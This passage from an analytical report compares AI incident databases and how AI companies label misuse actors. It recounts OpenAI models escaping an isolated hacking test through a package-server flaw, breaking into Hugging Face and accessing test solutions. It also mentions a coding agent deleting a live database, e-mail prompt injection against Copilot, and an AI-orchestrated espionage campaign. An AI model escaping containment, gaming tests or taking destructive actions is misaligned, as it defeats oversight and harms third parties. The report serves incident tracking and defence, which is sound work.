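| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An AIID incident with new labels | AIID | Taken from AIID | Cause, type of risk, severity |
| AIR | An event, campaign, coordinated warning or software flaw involving an AI agent | 17 kinds of public source | AIR, the year and a serial number | Supporting quotation, cause, how it became public, whether anyone suffered harm |

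The editors of AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) compile their list by hand. *Why We Need to Know More* lists AIAAIC's identifier and operator fields. The MIT tracker uses AIID's groupings of reports, so if AIID's editors wrongly merge two events, MIT's data will contain the same mistake.

### One break-in in two databases

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The announcement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), says that the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

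OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment. The models found a flaw in the server that fetched software packages for them, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, where they accessed solutions to the test. *Incident 1604* in the AI Incident Database collects 12 reports, including both companies' statements and a technical reconstruction that researchers published in September. The editor inferred the date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's account and listed later discoveries in the notes.

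AIM's ten records about the break-in are dated from 20 July to 6 September. The earliest, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), doesn't mention OpenAI, so someone who read only that record might take the agent for a criminal's tool.

The records are also inconsistent about basic facts. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, while OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) gives 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. In OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), the AI-written summary describes the break-in, but the AI-written explanation below it states that no harm has occurred and classifies the event as a hazard.

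AIM also merges events that AIID would probably record separately. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines the break-in with the behaviour of models from Meta and Anthropic. AIM probably does this because it builds its records from news coverage, and articles about a new event often mention earlier ones.

AIM's software can monitor far more news than AIID's editors could read. But anyone counting break-ins from AIM's records would count this one about ten times, and might miss separate events that share a record.

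### How AIR merged 602 candidates into 487 records

AIR, published in September 2026, combines software matching with human decisions. It covers AI agents, meaning systems that can take actions such as running code or sending e-mails. Kumar and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, CVE records, threat intelligence, academic demonstrations and court records. This produced 602 candidates.
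2. They looked for candidates that might describe the same thing, using exact identifiers, shared sources or quotations, matching companies and dates, and similar titles.
3. A curator reviewed every proposed match and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records.
4. Another person checked all 487 records and their labels. This reviewer could see the curator's choices, so the check doesn't show whether two people working independently would have agreed.

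Every record needs a source that the curators could retrieve and a supporting quotation from it. The curators set aside 52 leads that had no such source. Each accepted record gets a permanent number that will never be reused. AIR-2025-0061, for example, is the number for a case in which a coding agent at the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database.

AIR also keeps a list of which candidates went into each record and why, so outsiders can check a merge and dispute it. The evidence behind the matches in Microsoft and CrowdStrike's joint mapping of attackers is private, so outsiders can't check them in the same way.

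The curators mark a detail as unknown if the sources don't include it. They marked whether a safeguard worked as unknown in 390 of the 487 records, since an empty field could have suggested that there was no safeguard.

In 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, somebody suffered actual harm. This share depends heavily on how the events became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
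|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| An AI system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone disclosed a flaw responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall from 38% to 31% (184 of 587), although agents would be no safer. Kumar and colleagues focus on 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, and 24% of these involved actual harm. When they excluded the ten websites that supplied the most records, the figure rose to 40%.

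The share therefore reflects what people publish about agents, and a company can't use it to estimate how likely its own agent is to cause harm. That would require knowing how many agents are in use and how often they fail unnoticed. Kumar and colleagues state this limitation and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives the employer an interest in how the registry classifies events.

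### Linking new reports automatically

AIID had about 750 incidents in 2024, and its numbers have since passed 1,600. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando et al., 2025) tested whether software could help AIID's editors match new reports to existing incidents, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents.

Their software turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then ranks every incident by its similarity to a new report. The researchers trained the software on three-quarters of the data and reserved 475 reports for the final test.

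The best model put the right incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports. Given only the reports' titles, it did so for 77.2%. An older search method that looks for shared words reached 58.4%.

These results suggest that the software could save editors a lot of searching. But the test reports belonged to incidents already in the database, so the study doesn't show how well the software would recognise a new event. As the researchers added training data in chronological batches, top-three accuracy rose unevenly from 92.1% to 95.3%. They used the same test reports each time, so this didn't test how the software would handle future news either.

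Matching misuse actors this way would be much harder. Two articles about the same warehouse accident usually share a place, a company and a number of injured workers. Alder's and Birch's published accounts of a payroll fraudster might be just as similar even if the two companies had banned different people.

### When a near miss counts

AIID accepts a near miss only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. For example, an event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because then a built-in safeguard worked.

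AIM would classify an event that could plausibly lead to harm as a hazard, while AIAAIC's definition of an incident includes events that could cause harm. AIR includes demonstrations but labels them separately. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written e-mail could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. AIR recorded this and labelled it as having no documented harm to customers. Under AIID's rules, a demonstration like this would normally be an "issue", meaning a risk that hasn't yet led to an incident.

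These differences affect which misuse actors appear in public records. Suppose Alder's model refused to write the fraudulent payroll e-mails and Alder then banned the user. AIID's editors would probably not count this as an incident, because the safeguard worked. They could count it as one if the model had written the e-mails for the same user, in response to the same request, and a bank employee had stopped a victim's payment at the last moment.

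### What companies have to report

Most laws set a higher threshold than the databases do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main rules as they stood in mid-2026.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
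- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, serious incidents must be reported within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies and 15 days otherwise. Near misses don't have to be reported. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that reports on high-risk AI systems go to national authorities. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks report to the EU's AI Office under Article 55.

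California's SB 53 applies only to a few developers of the most advanced models. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control over a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is harmed, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

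A developer has 15 days to report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident but applies only from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting duties as of May 2026.

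The Hugging Face break-in may not meet these definitions. The public accounts don't mention deaths or injuries, so it wouldn't count as a loss of control under SB 53. It might count as deception, but only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that met the law's other conditions.

Classification can also affect the reporting deadline. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure, while other AIM records classify it as harm to property. If the harm was serious enough, the EU AI Act could give the provider of a high-risk system two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, but 15 days to report harm to property.

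Sidhu and colleagues discuss proposals to make companies report every incident and near miss. Supporters argue that small harms can add up to a serious problem that nobody would notice from individual cases. But companies would have to write many more reports, which would also take more work to read.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) is a template for describing incidents, intended to make reports easier to compare. According to the OECD, its staff began with 88 possible criteria and reduced them to 29, seven of them mandatory. The template doesn't oblige companies to report anything.

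None of these rules would help Birch much. An ordinary payroll fraud would rarely be serious enough to report, and the reports go to authorities instead of other AI companies. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU isn't required to combine or publish the reports it receives, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure.

### Where a misuse actor would fit

To help companies recognise a misuse actor, an incident record would need somewhere to identify that actor, and ideally links to other databases and to cyber identifiers such as CVE numbers. The five databases offer only some of this:

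| Database | Can it identify a misuse actor? | Can it link to another database? | Can it hold a cyber identifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Yes, as a deployer | In source links or notes | In notes, but not in a dedicated field |
| OECD AIM | Only in the summary | Through links to news articles | Only in the summary |
| AIAAIC | Possibly, as an operator | Not among its main fields | Not among its main fields |
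| MIT tracker | No, but it shows whether a human acted intentionally | Yes, to AIID | Not among its main fields |
| AIR | No dedicated field | Through its sources | Yes, with optional links to CVE and to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI |

The OECD's framework lets a reporter list intentional misuse as a cause. Sidhu and colleagues propose a more detailed template that would assign each incident an ID and mark dates as known, estimated or unknown. The template includes "user behaviour" as a possible cause, but has no dedicated fields for the user's identity, a CVE number or another database's identifier.

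AIID comes closest to an actor list. Its deployer field is for whoever used the AI system, including attackers, and Atherton and McGregor allow editors to enter a named group or a cluster of accounts. If Birch published its findings under the name Paper Heron, the editors could use that name in every incident involving the same user. They can record a relationship between two names, or merge them if the sources clearly show that both refer to the same person or organisation. After a merge, the old entry redirects to the remaining one, much as a report on UNC2452 now leads to APT29.

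A mistaken merge changes every incident in which the deleted name appears, and editors can't undo it with their normal tools. The database suggests possible duplicates based on similar names, but Atherton and McGregor warn editors never to merge entries for that reason alone.

If nobody has published a name for the attacker, AIID uses a general category such as "scammers". Editors avoid entries such as "Unknown Actor", which would group unrelated people together without describing what they did, though "scammers" also covers many unrelated people. Mandiant can give an unidentified attacker an UNC number and attach later activity to it, but AIID has no equivalent of its own. If Alder and Birch each published an account that didn't name the attacker, both incidents would list "scammers" as the deployer, and readers couldn't tell from this whether the same attacker was responsible for both.

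The Hugging Face record shows another problem with the deployer field. The field correctly lists OpenAI, which was running the test, but an attacker who had used OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face would have been listed in the same field. The record also lists OpenAI as the developer and, with Hugging Face, as a harmed party. Readers have to work out from the description that no outside attacker was involved.

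The record also uses the broader category "AI agent system deployers". The AI Incident Database's page for that category lists the break-in alongside a test in which an Anthropic model compromised a real company's application. The two events have different deployers, and the shared category means only that they played the same role.

AIR's categories handle this difference better. The break-in would fit its category for failures without an attacker, and a separate label would show that the agents themselves had acted. But the registry has no dedicated field for naming an attacker. It also excludes deepfakes and most events that don't involve an agent's tools or permissions, so a fraudster who only asked a chatbot to write e-mails might not appear.

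### What never reaches a public database

Public databases depend on someone disclosing an event, so harm inside a private organisation may never appear. Atherton and McGregor warn that AIID probably gives too much weight to wealthy countries, well-known companies and English-language reporting.

The number of records can also be a poor measure of the number of people affected. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching incidents in 2024, each about one person. The 12 incidents in 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some records summarised many conversations.

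Even a detailed public record usually lacks the evidence an investigator would want. AIID has 12 reports on the Hugging Face case, for example, but still lists one of the models as "unidentified". Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that databases of public information rarely include a user's prompts, an agent's activity logs or its chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before acting). They recommend that companies keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

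Public incident records lack most of the evidence that could identify a banned user, such as the payment details and IP addresses in Alder's file A-31. A record of that case would probably contain little more than the paragraph Alder published.

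## How AI companies name and describe misuse actors

Alder's published paragraph didn't give the payroll fraudster a name. Real AI companies usually publish some kind of label for such actors, but they choose it in different ways.

| Company | Usual label | Examples | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A number | GTG-1002, GTG-20006 | A person, a group, a company or several related operations |
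| OpenAI | A nickname, a description or another firm's name | "Uncle Spam", "Korean-language operators", Storm-2035 | Usually an operation |
| Google | Its existing name for the group | UNC1069, now MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE | A hacking group or activity cluster |
| Microsoft | Its existing name, or a new one in the same system | Storm-2945, part of Midnight Blizzard | A hacking group or activity cluster |

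### Nicknames and existing names

In June 2025, OpenAI reported on operations it called "Sneer Review", "High Five" and "Uncle Spam". Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* lists them beside Storm-2035, a Microsoft label that OpenAI used for an Iranian campaign. The contents page of OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, also mixes naming styles. It lists one case as "Nine—emdash Line", apparently a pun on China's "nine-dash line" in the South China Sea and the em dash, which people associate with chatbots. It lists another simply as "Korean-language operators".

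A nickname lets readers follow a case from one report to the next. OpenAI used "Stop News" for activity it called "recidivist", meaning that the people behind it had come back. A description is harder to reuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) is about a "Cambodia-based scam operation", a phrase that would fit many others. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel, so other investigators at least have a name to search for.

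OpenAI's nicknames tend to describe an operation's subject. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) calls two clusters "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". If the people behind "Tech and Tariffs" moved on to another subject, OpenAI would have to keep a misleading name or invent a second one for the same people. An operation's name can also appear on an alias list as a group's name, as Grizzly Steppe did.

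OpenAI is more careful with hackers whom security firms already track. Its *Cyber Operation* (2025) states that a set of banned ChatGPT accounts "overlapped" with public reporting on UNK_DROPPITCH, a name from the security firm Proofpoint, and UTA0388, a name from Volexity. OpenAI credits each name to the firm that coined it and doesn't claim that the two names refer to the same group.

Google was tracking hackers long before anyone misused its Gemini models, so its reports on AI misuse can use names its customers know. One group it reported misusing Gemini in 2025 was UNC1069, a North Korean cluster. The table in Google Threat Intelligence Group's announcement of the new naming system lists this group as MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Readers could easily confuse that name with Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian group.

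When Microsoft found a new cluster of hackers who relied heavily on AI, it labeled the group Storm-2945, the same kind of provisional name it gives other hackers.

### What a GTG number means

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) introduced GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic didn't explain the abbreviation or the number, and didn't link the group to any name that security firms already used.

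Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse explains that GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group". By then the group numbers had five digits instead of four, and the report doesn't explain either format. It mentions "GTG-10002, as previously reported", which is almost certainly GTG-1002 with an extra zero. Searching the report for "GTG-1002" returns no results.

The numbers do seem to follow a pattern. The report attaches 39 of them to its own cases, and the first digit mostly matches where the actor comes from:

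| First digit | Numbers | Actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | All Chinese |
| 2 | 4 | All Russian |
| 3 | 5 | All Iranian |
| 5 | 9 | Criminals, activists, private firms and individuals from various countries |
| 8 | 4 | Actors linked to the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Yemen and an Iranian opposition movement |
| 0 | 1 | A Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic |

The second digit appears to show the type of misuse. It is 7 in all six weapons cases, 4 in all nine influence operations, 6 for all seven companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude's abilities, and 0 in most of the hacking cases. On this reading, GTG-20006 would be the sixth Russian hacking group on Anthropic's list, and GTG-1002 would be the second Chinese one. The extra digit in GTG-20006 may have been added to make room for more than 99 actors of each type.

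This is only a guess from the published cases, and some of them don't fit. For example, the number for the Russian operation in the Central African Republic should start with a 2, but it doesn't. Some surveillance cases start with a 4 and others with a 0. If the guess is right, Anthropic's numbers are more like CrowdStrike's animal names than CVE numbers, because they include a judgement about the actor. Anthropic might have to renumber an actor if it changed its mind about the actor's country. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing a short key to its numbers.

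The numbers also don't all refer to the same kind of thing. GTG-54006 is one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts. GTG-34001 covers operations at three separate Iranian institutions, and GTG-14021 covers a Chinese police unit, a police academy student and a state security bureau. GTG-16001 is DeepSeek, an AI company that was already well known by its own name.

Five cases involving biological research have no GTG numbers. Anthropic withheld the researchers' institutions and countries because the researchers are working scientists who could come to harm, and it doesn't claim that they intended any harm themselves. Giving them GTG numbers would mean calling them "threat groups", which is an accusation in itself. Anthropic could have used plain case numbers instead, so that other AI companies could refer to the cases without accusing or identifying anyone.

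Others have already begun to use the GTG numbers. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hackers, tags its entry for Anthropic's 2025 report with GTG-1002 and lists 37 GTG numbers for the September 2026 report. Labels for DeepSeek and Alibaba therefore appear in the catalogue alongside those for hackers. The later list omits GTG-10002, so the tags don't connect Anthropic's two accounts of that group. It also omits GTG-20006, which has the best-documented links to older names.

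### From GTG-20006 to ICE RELIC

GTG-20006 is an espionage group that used Claude against government and defence organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". This wording is weaker than saying that GTG-20006 is Midnight Blizzard, or that Anthropic reached that conclusion from its own evidence.

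The public reporting probably includes Microsoft's July report (Microsoft, 2026) on a campaign against hotel Wi-Fi networks that it named CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic points to the report as an account of the methods GTG-20006 used against hotel guests. Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard. It based this attribution on similarities in technique and choice of victims, including some to Storm-2372, another sub-cluster of the same group. Microsoft also noticed a resemblance to an earlier operation by Forest Blizzard, its name for APT28, but decided that the campaign belonged to Storm-2945.

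From Midnight Blizzard, a reader can continue to the names that other firms use:

| Link | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 to Storm-2945 | Anthropic refers readers to Microsoft's report on the campaign, but doesn't mention Storm-2945 | Likely, but Anthropic doesn't state it |
| Storm-2945 to Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft's own assessment, with reasons | Good, but Storm-2945 is only part of the larger group |
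| Midnight Blizzard to CrowdStrike's Cozy Bear | Both firms used these names as an example when they announced their joint mapping | Strong |
| Midnight Blizzard to Mandiant's APT29 | Microsoft and MITRE both connect the names | Strong for the core group, but the firms may draw its boundaries differently |
| APT29 to Google's ICE RELIC | Google renamed its own group | Certain |

Even when it announced the joint mapping, Microsoft wrote only that other vendors "might" refer to Midnight Blizzard as Cozy Bear, APT29 or UNC2452.

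Each link in this chain is reasonable, but GTG-20006 and APT29 aren't aliases. GTG-20006 probably belongs to a part of the group that Google calls ICE RELIC. If someone listed it as another name for APT29, software using that list would attribute the SolarWinds attack of 2020 to the people who used Claude in 2026. The two sets of attackers may work for the same intelligence service, but neither company's account shows that the same people took part in both operations.

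The first two links may also be less independent than they look. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic then described its own attribution as consistent with public reporting. If that reporting was Microsoft's, each company may have relied partly on the other. The two reports therefore shouldn't count as separate confirmations that the group is Russian.

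CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* is about as cautious as Anthropic. It says that the actor's behaviour matched behaviour linked to Midnight Blizzard, but doesn't identify the actor as Midnight Blizzard.

The two companies also gave different names to the attackers' tools. Microsoft calls one malicious program CornFlake and says it poses as a "Cloud Sync Service". Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc". These may well be the same program, but neither company says so.

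### One number for several ShinyHunters affiliates

Microsoft gave one part of Midnight Blizzard its own label, whereas Anthropic used a single label, GTG-50014, for several clusters of criminals who stole data and demanded money for it. Anthropic suspects that they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts. The clusters seemed to use their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they were "part of the same overall operation".

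This may be a good description of how ShinyHunters works, since a loose collective doesn't have the fixed membership of a military unit. But the single number makes it hard to tell who did what. Anthropic describes one French-speaking operator in detail and gives three online aliases. Elsewhere, the case study refers to "another affiliate", "the same attacker" and "this threat actor", and the reader can't always tell whether two passages are about the same people.

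Suppose Birch finds an account belonging to the French-speaking operator. If Birch reported that it had found GTG-50014, Alder would not know whether to look for this operator or for a different affiliate with different tools. If Birch banned everyone whose activity resembled some part of the GTG-50014 case study, it would be combining evidence about people who may never have worked together.

Anthropic could keep GTG-50014 for the collective and give each cluster its own number, as Microsoft did with Storm-2945. This would also make mistakes easier to correct. If one of the suspected affiliates turned out to be unconnected to ShinyHunters, Anthropic could remove that cluster without dividing up the whole case. CrowdStrike had to make a similar division when it split LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA into three.

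### Mapping 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK

Companies can also compare what misuse actors do, even when they use different names for them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic tested how well ATT&CK describes hackers who use Claude. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse.

The researchers extracted techniques from a summary of what each account had done and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques across all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics, which are the goals that techniques serve, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. There were about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 techniques, so the researchers seem to have counted each technique once per account, however often the account used it.

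The most common technique family, "Develop Capabilities", appeared in 574 accounts, or 69%. Most of these users wanted help writing malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network.

These percentages cover only 832 of the accounts Anthropic banned, not everyone who misuses Claude for hacking. The researchers selected those accounts because they had enough detail to identify techniques. An account that Anthropic's software blocked after two requests would be less likely to qualify. The study also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, although one person can have many accounts, as the Bangladeshi operator did. The number of people who used a technique could therefore be considerably smaller than the number of accounts.

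Guru and colleagues report that all the observations fitted ATT&CK's categories, but their method made this result likely. They selected accounts that they could map to ATT&CK and then looked for its techniques in the summaries, so behaviour without an ATT&CK number would not have been counted.

### Behaviour without a number

The number of techniques an actor uses can fail to show how dangerous the actor is. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's scale for how dangerous a case of misuse is. The group used 30 techniques, more than the median account, but dozens of accounts that Anthropic considered a medium risk had similar profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

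According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 stood out for how it combined the techniques. Its operators built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and decide for itself what to do next. Anthropic estimated in its 2025 report that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. ATT&CK has numbers for the individual steps but none for an AI agent choosing and connecting them, so the same list of techniques could describe a team of people typing commands by hand.

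Version 18 of ATT&CK already had a technique number, T1588.007, for attackers who obtain AI tools to help with their operations. But that number would apply equally to GTG-1002 and to someone who asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in a phishing e-mail.

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing techniques and cover AI agents that make decisions or run an attack. They reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was "in active conversations with MITRE" about this, but didn't report MITRE's view. The new categories would fit awkwardly among techniques, which describe what an attacker does, because autonomy concerns who decides to do it. Autonomy can also vary within a single operation. In the GTG-20006 case, people chose each target, but scheduled jobs copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. A separate autonomy field, filled in for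 each activity, might work better than another technique number.

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, organised like ATT&CK. It covers techniques such as hiding instructions in text that a model will read and copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Several of Anthropic's cases involve attacks like these. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, planted instructions that made an AI vendor's test system reveal its passwords, and the seven Chinese companies collected Claude's answers to train their own models.

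ATLAS adds much less when the AI works as the attacker wants. Alder's payroll fraudster, for example, may not have attacked the model. An investigator could use ATT&CK to classify the phishing and ATLAS to classify any attempt to trick the model, but neither catalogue was designed to record how much of the work the model did.

Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which other researchers in the field also use. The scale has six categories for how far an operation's content spreads. A Kenyan campaign that stayed within its own network of fake accounts and local influencers was in Category One, while a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which had a radio station, was in Category Four. Two companies could use the scale to compare their cases even if they named the actors differently.

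### Are AI companies repeating the vendors' fragmentation?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each created their own labels for misuse actors, and Anthropic changed its format without explaining either version. The group behind the hotel campaign, which already had many names, now has two more. Anthropic doesn't give OpenAI's names for any of its cases, even though the two companies exchange information.

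Anthropic has a good reason to use its own numbers for threat actors. It sees conversations with Claude, while Microsoft sees attacks on its customers, so neither can be certain that the other's cluster covers the same activity as its own. If Anthropic had used Microsoft's name "Midnight Blizzard", it would have claimed more than it knew. FireEye avoided the same mistake in 2020 by calling the SolarWinds intruder UNC2452.

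AI companies have also avoided some of the security vendors' habits. OpenAI has used Microsoft's name for an Iranian campaign and credited Proofpoint and Volexity for names they coined. It also linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor OpenAI called "A2Z". Security vendors took years to start publishing such links systematically.

Most misuse actors have no established name, so they can't be included in a mapping like Microsoft and CrowdStrike's, which matches the two companies' names for the same group. Of the 39 GTG numbers in Anthropic's September 2026 report, only GTG-20006 and GTG-50014 are tied to hacking groups that security firms already followed. About 15 others refer to a real company or institution that anyone can search for, such as a French advertising agency or an Iranian propaganda office. For most of the rest, including a Bangladeshi producer of fake news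 and a team of Russian freelancers who designed military drones, the GTG number is the only label.

Other AI companies may encounter the same actors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat activity "is not always limited to one AI model". Anthropic found that the Chinese studio behind GTG-15001, which ran a network of deceptive dating apps, used models from several companies for different tasks. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies but didn't name them publicly, so the public can't tell whether any of them has described the studio under another label.

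The Kenyan campaign comes closest to the situation of Alder and Birch. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after a ban. Anthropic investigated, found an account that was producing political posts in batches of 50, and called the case GTG-54004. The tip worked without a shared name, but Anthropic doesn't say what OpenAI calls the people it banned, or whether they are the same people who were using Claude. A third company that found similar posts could look up GTG-54004, but wouldn't know which of OpenAI's cases to compare it with.

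## What evidence could show that two companies see the same actor

OpenAI and Anthropic would have to compare evidence from their own platforms to find out whether the people behind GTG-54004 are the same people OpenAI banned. Each company holds several kinds of evidence, and the kinds that identify a person best are usually the riskiest to share.

### What an AI company can compare

The ratings below are rough, because nobody seems to have measured these properties across several AI companies' accounts.

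| Evidence | How distinctive is it? | How long does it last? | How easily can an actor change it? | How sensitive is it to share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses and phone numbers | Very, if only one person uses them | Often until the next ban | E-mail addresses easily, phone numbers with some effort | Highly |
| Payment details | Very, unless the card is stolen | Months or years | With some effort and cost | Highly |
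| IP addresses | Weakly, since many people can share one | Hours to months | Very easily | Fairly, and many privacy laws treat them as personal data |
| Devices, servers and scripts | Moderately | Weeks to years | At a cost | Moderately |
| Prompts and files | Anything from hardly to extremely | As long as the actor reuses them | Easily, if the actor thinks of it | Highly, since they may contain victims' data |
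| Behaviour | Usually weakly | Often years | With difficulty | Slightly, if reduced to technique numbers |

Alder's file on the payroll fraudster contains most of these kinds of evidence. The user had a new e-mail address and payment card by the time they reached Birch, so comparing those would find no match. The broken program is a better clue, because two strangers are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place unless they got the program from the same seller. Prompts vary the most in how useful they are as evidence. Millions of people could ask for the spelling in an e-mail to be corrected, but a long set of instructions pasted into hundreds of accounts may come from one operation.

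Attackers also reuse equipment to save money. In a credit-card fraud described in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), the best warning sign was an existing check for suspicious devices, such as simulated phones or one device running many accounts. The fraudster who replaced an e-mail address and a card might still keep the same virtual machine. But this check shows that somebody is running accounts in an organised way, which isn't enough to show that two accounts have the same owner.

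*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) lists similar clues for linking accounts on different platforms, including usernames, activity patterns and traces left by a device or an upload. The researchers didn't test how well such links work.

Investigators usually combine clues. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request, led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Timing helped identify the MiniMax accounts, which redirected nearly half their traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

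Anthropic was highly confident in all three attributions, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors. It didn't publish the metadata or explain how those companies had determined that the actors were the same.

### Can behaviour identify a group?

Attackers change their behaviour less readily than their indicators. In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero tested whether behaviour also tells groups apart. They matched names across the 152 groups in ATT&CK and the 800 in Malpedia to get a combined list of 807, then looked for behaviour that the records linked to only one group.

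Of the 152 ATT&CK groups, 52 (34%) used a technique that no other group used. Most techniques are shared much more widely. For example, 79 groups relied on victims opening a malicious file. Unique software was more common, and 73% of ATT&CK groups used some. In Malpedia, which covers many lesser-known groups, the figure was 24%.

The researchers also searched thousands of threat reports for CVE numbers and more techniques. Even when they combined techniques, software and exploited flaws, 516 of the 807 groups (64%) had no unique behaviour.

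The 64% figure reflects how little anyone has published about many groups as well as how much attackers resemble each other. Of the 516 groups with nothing unique, 389 had no recorded behaviour of any kind. Among the 418 groups with at least some recorded behaviour, 291, or 70%, had something unique.

Missing data can also make behaviour look more distinctive than it is. ATT&CK linked only APT28 to network denial of service (flooding a service with traffic until it stops working), but the attack is common and other groups have almost certainly used it. The share of groups with unique software fell when the researchers moved from ATT&CK to Malpedia, but it is hard to say what the share would be with complete records.

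A group with no unique technique might still have an unusual combination of common ones. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of techniques two groups share by the number that at least one of them uses. The average for all pairs was only 0.07, so most combinations looked quite different. But a high score can come from common techniques alone. The groups TA459 and APT12 each had five recorded techniques and shared three, which gives 3/7, or 0.43, one of the highest scores in the study. All three shared techniques were common ones, such as sending malicious attachments.

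Matching banned accounts by technique number would be even less reliable. "Develop Capabilities" appeared in 69% of the accounts that Anthropic mapped to ATT&CK. If Birch's accounts were similar, about 48% of randomly chosen pairs would share it (0.69 × 0.69). A rare technique would narrow the search, but Birch would still need something more specific before claiming to have found A-31. Saha and the other researchers cite interviews with 15 ransomware investigators, who relied more on concrete indicators than on techniques, which they considered too generic.

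AI tools probably make behaviour even less distinctive, although no published study seems to have measured the effect. Investigators have long used odd coding habits and language mistakes to connect attacks, and a model can remove both. When an AI agent chooses the next step, as it often did for GTG-1002, the sequence of techniques may reflect the model more than its user. Investigators could then mistake unrelated actors who use the same model for one actor, or fail to recognise an actor who has switched models.

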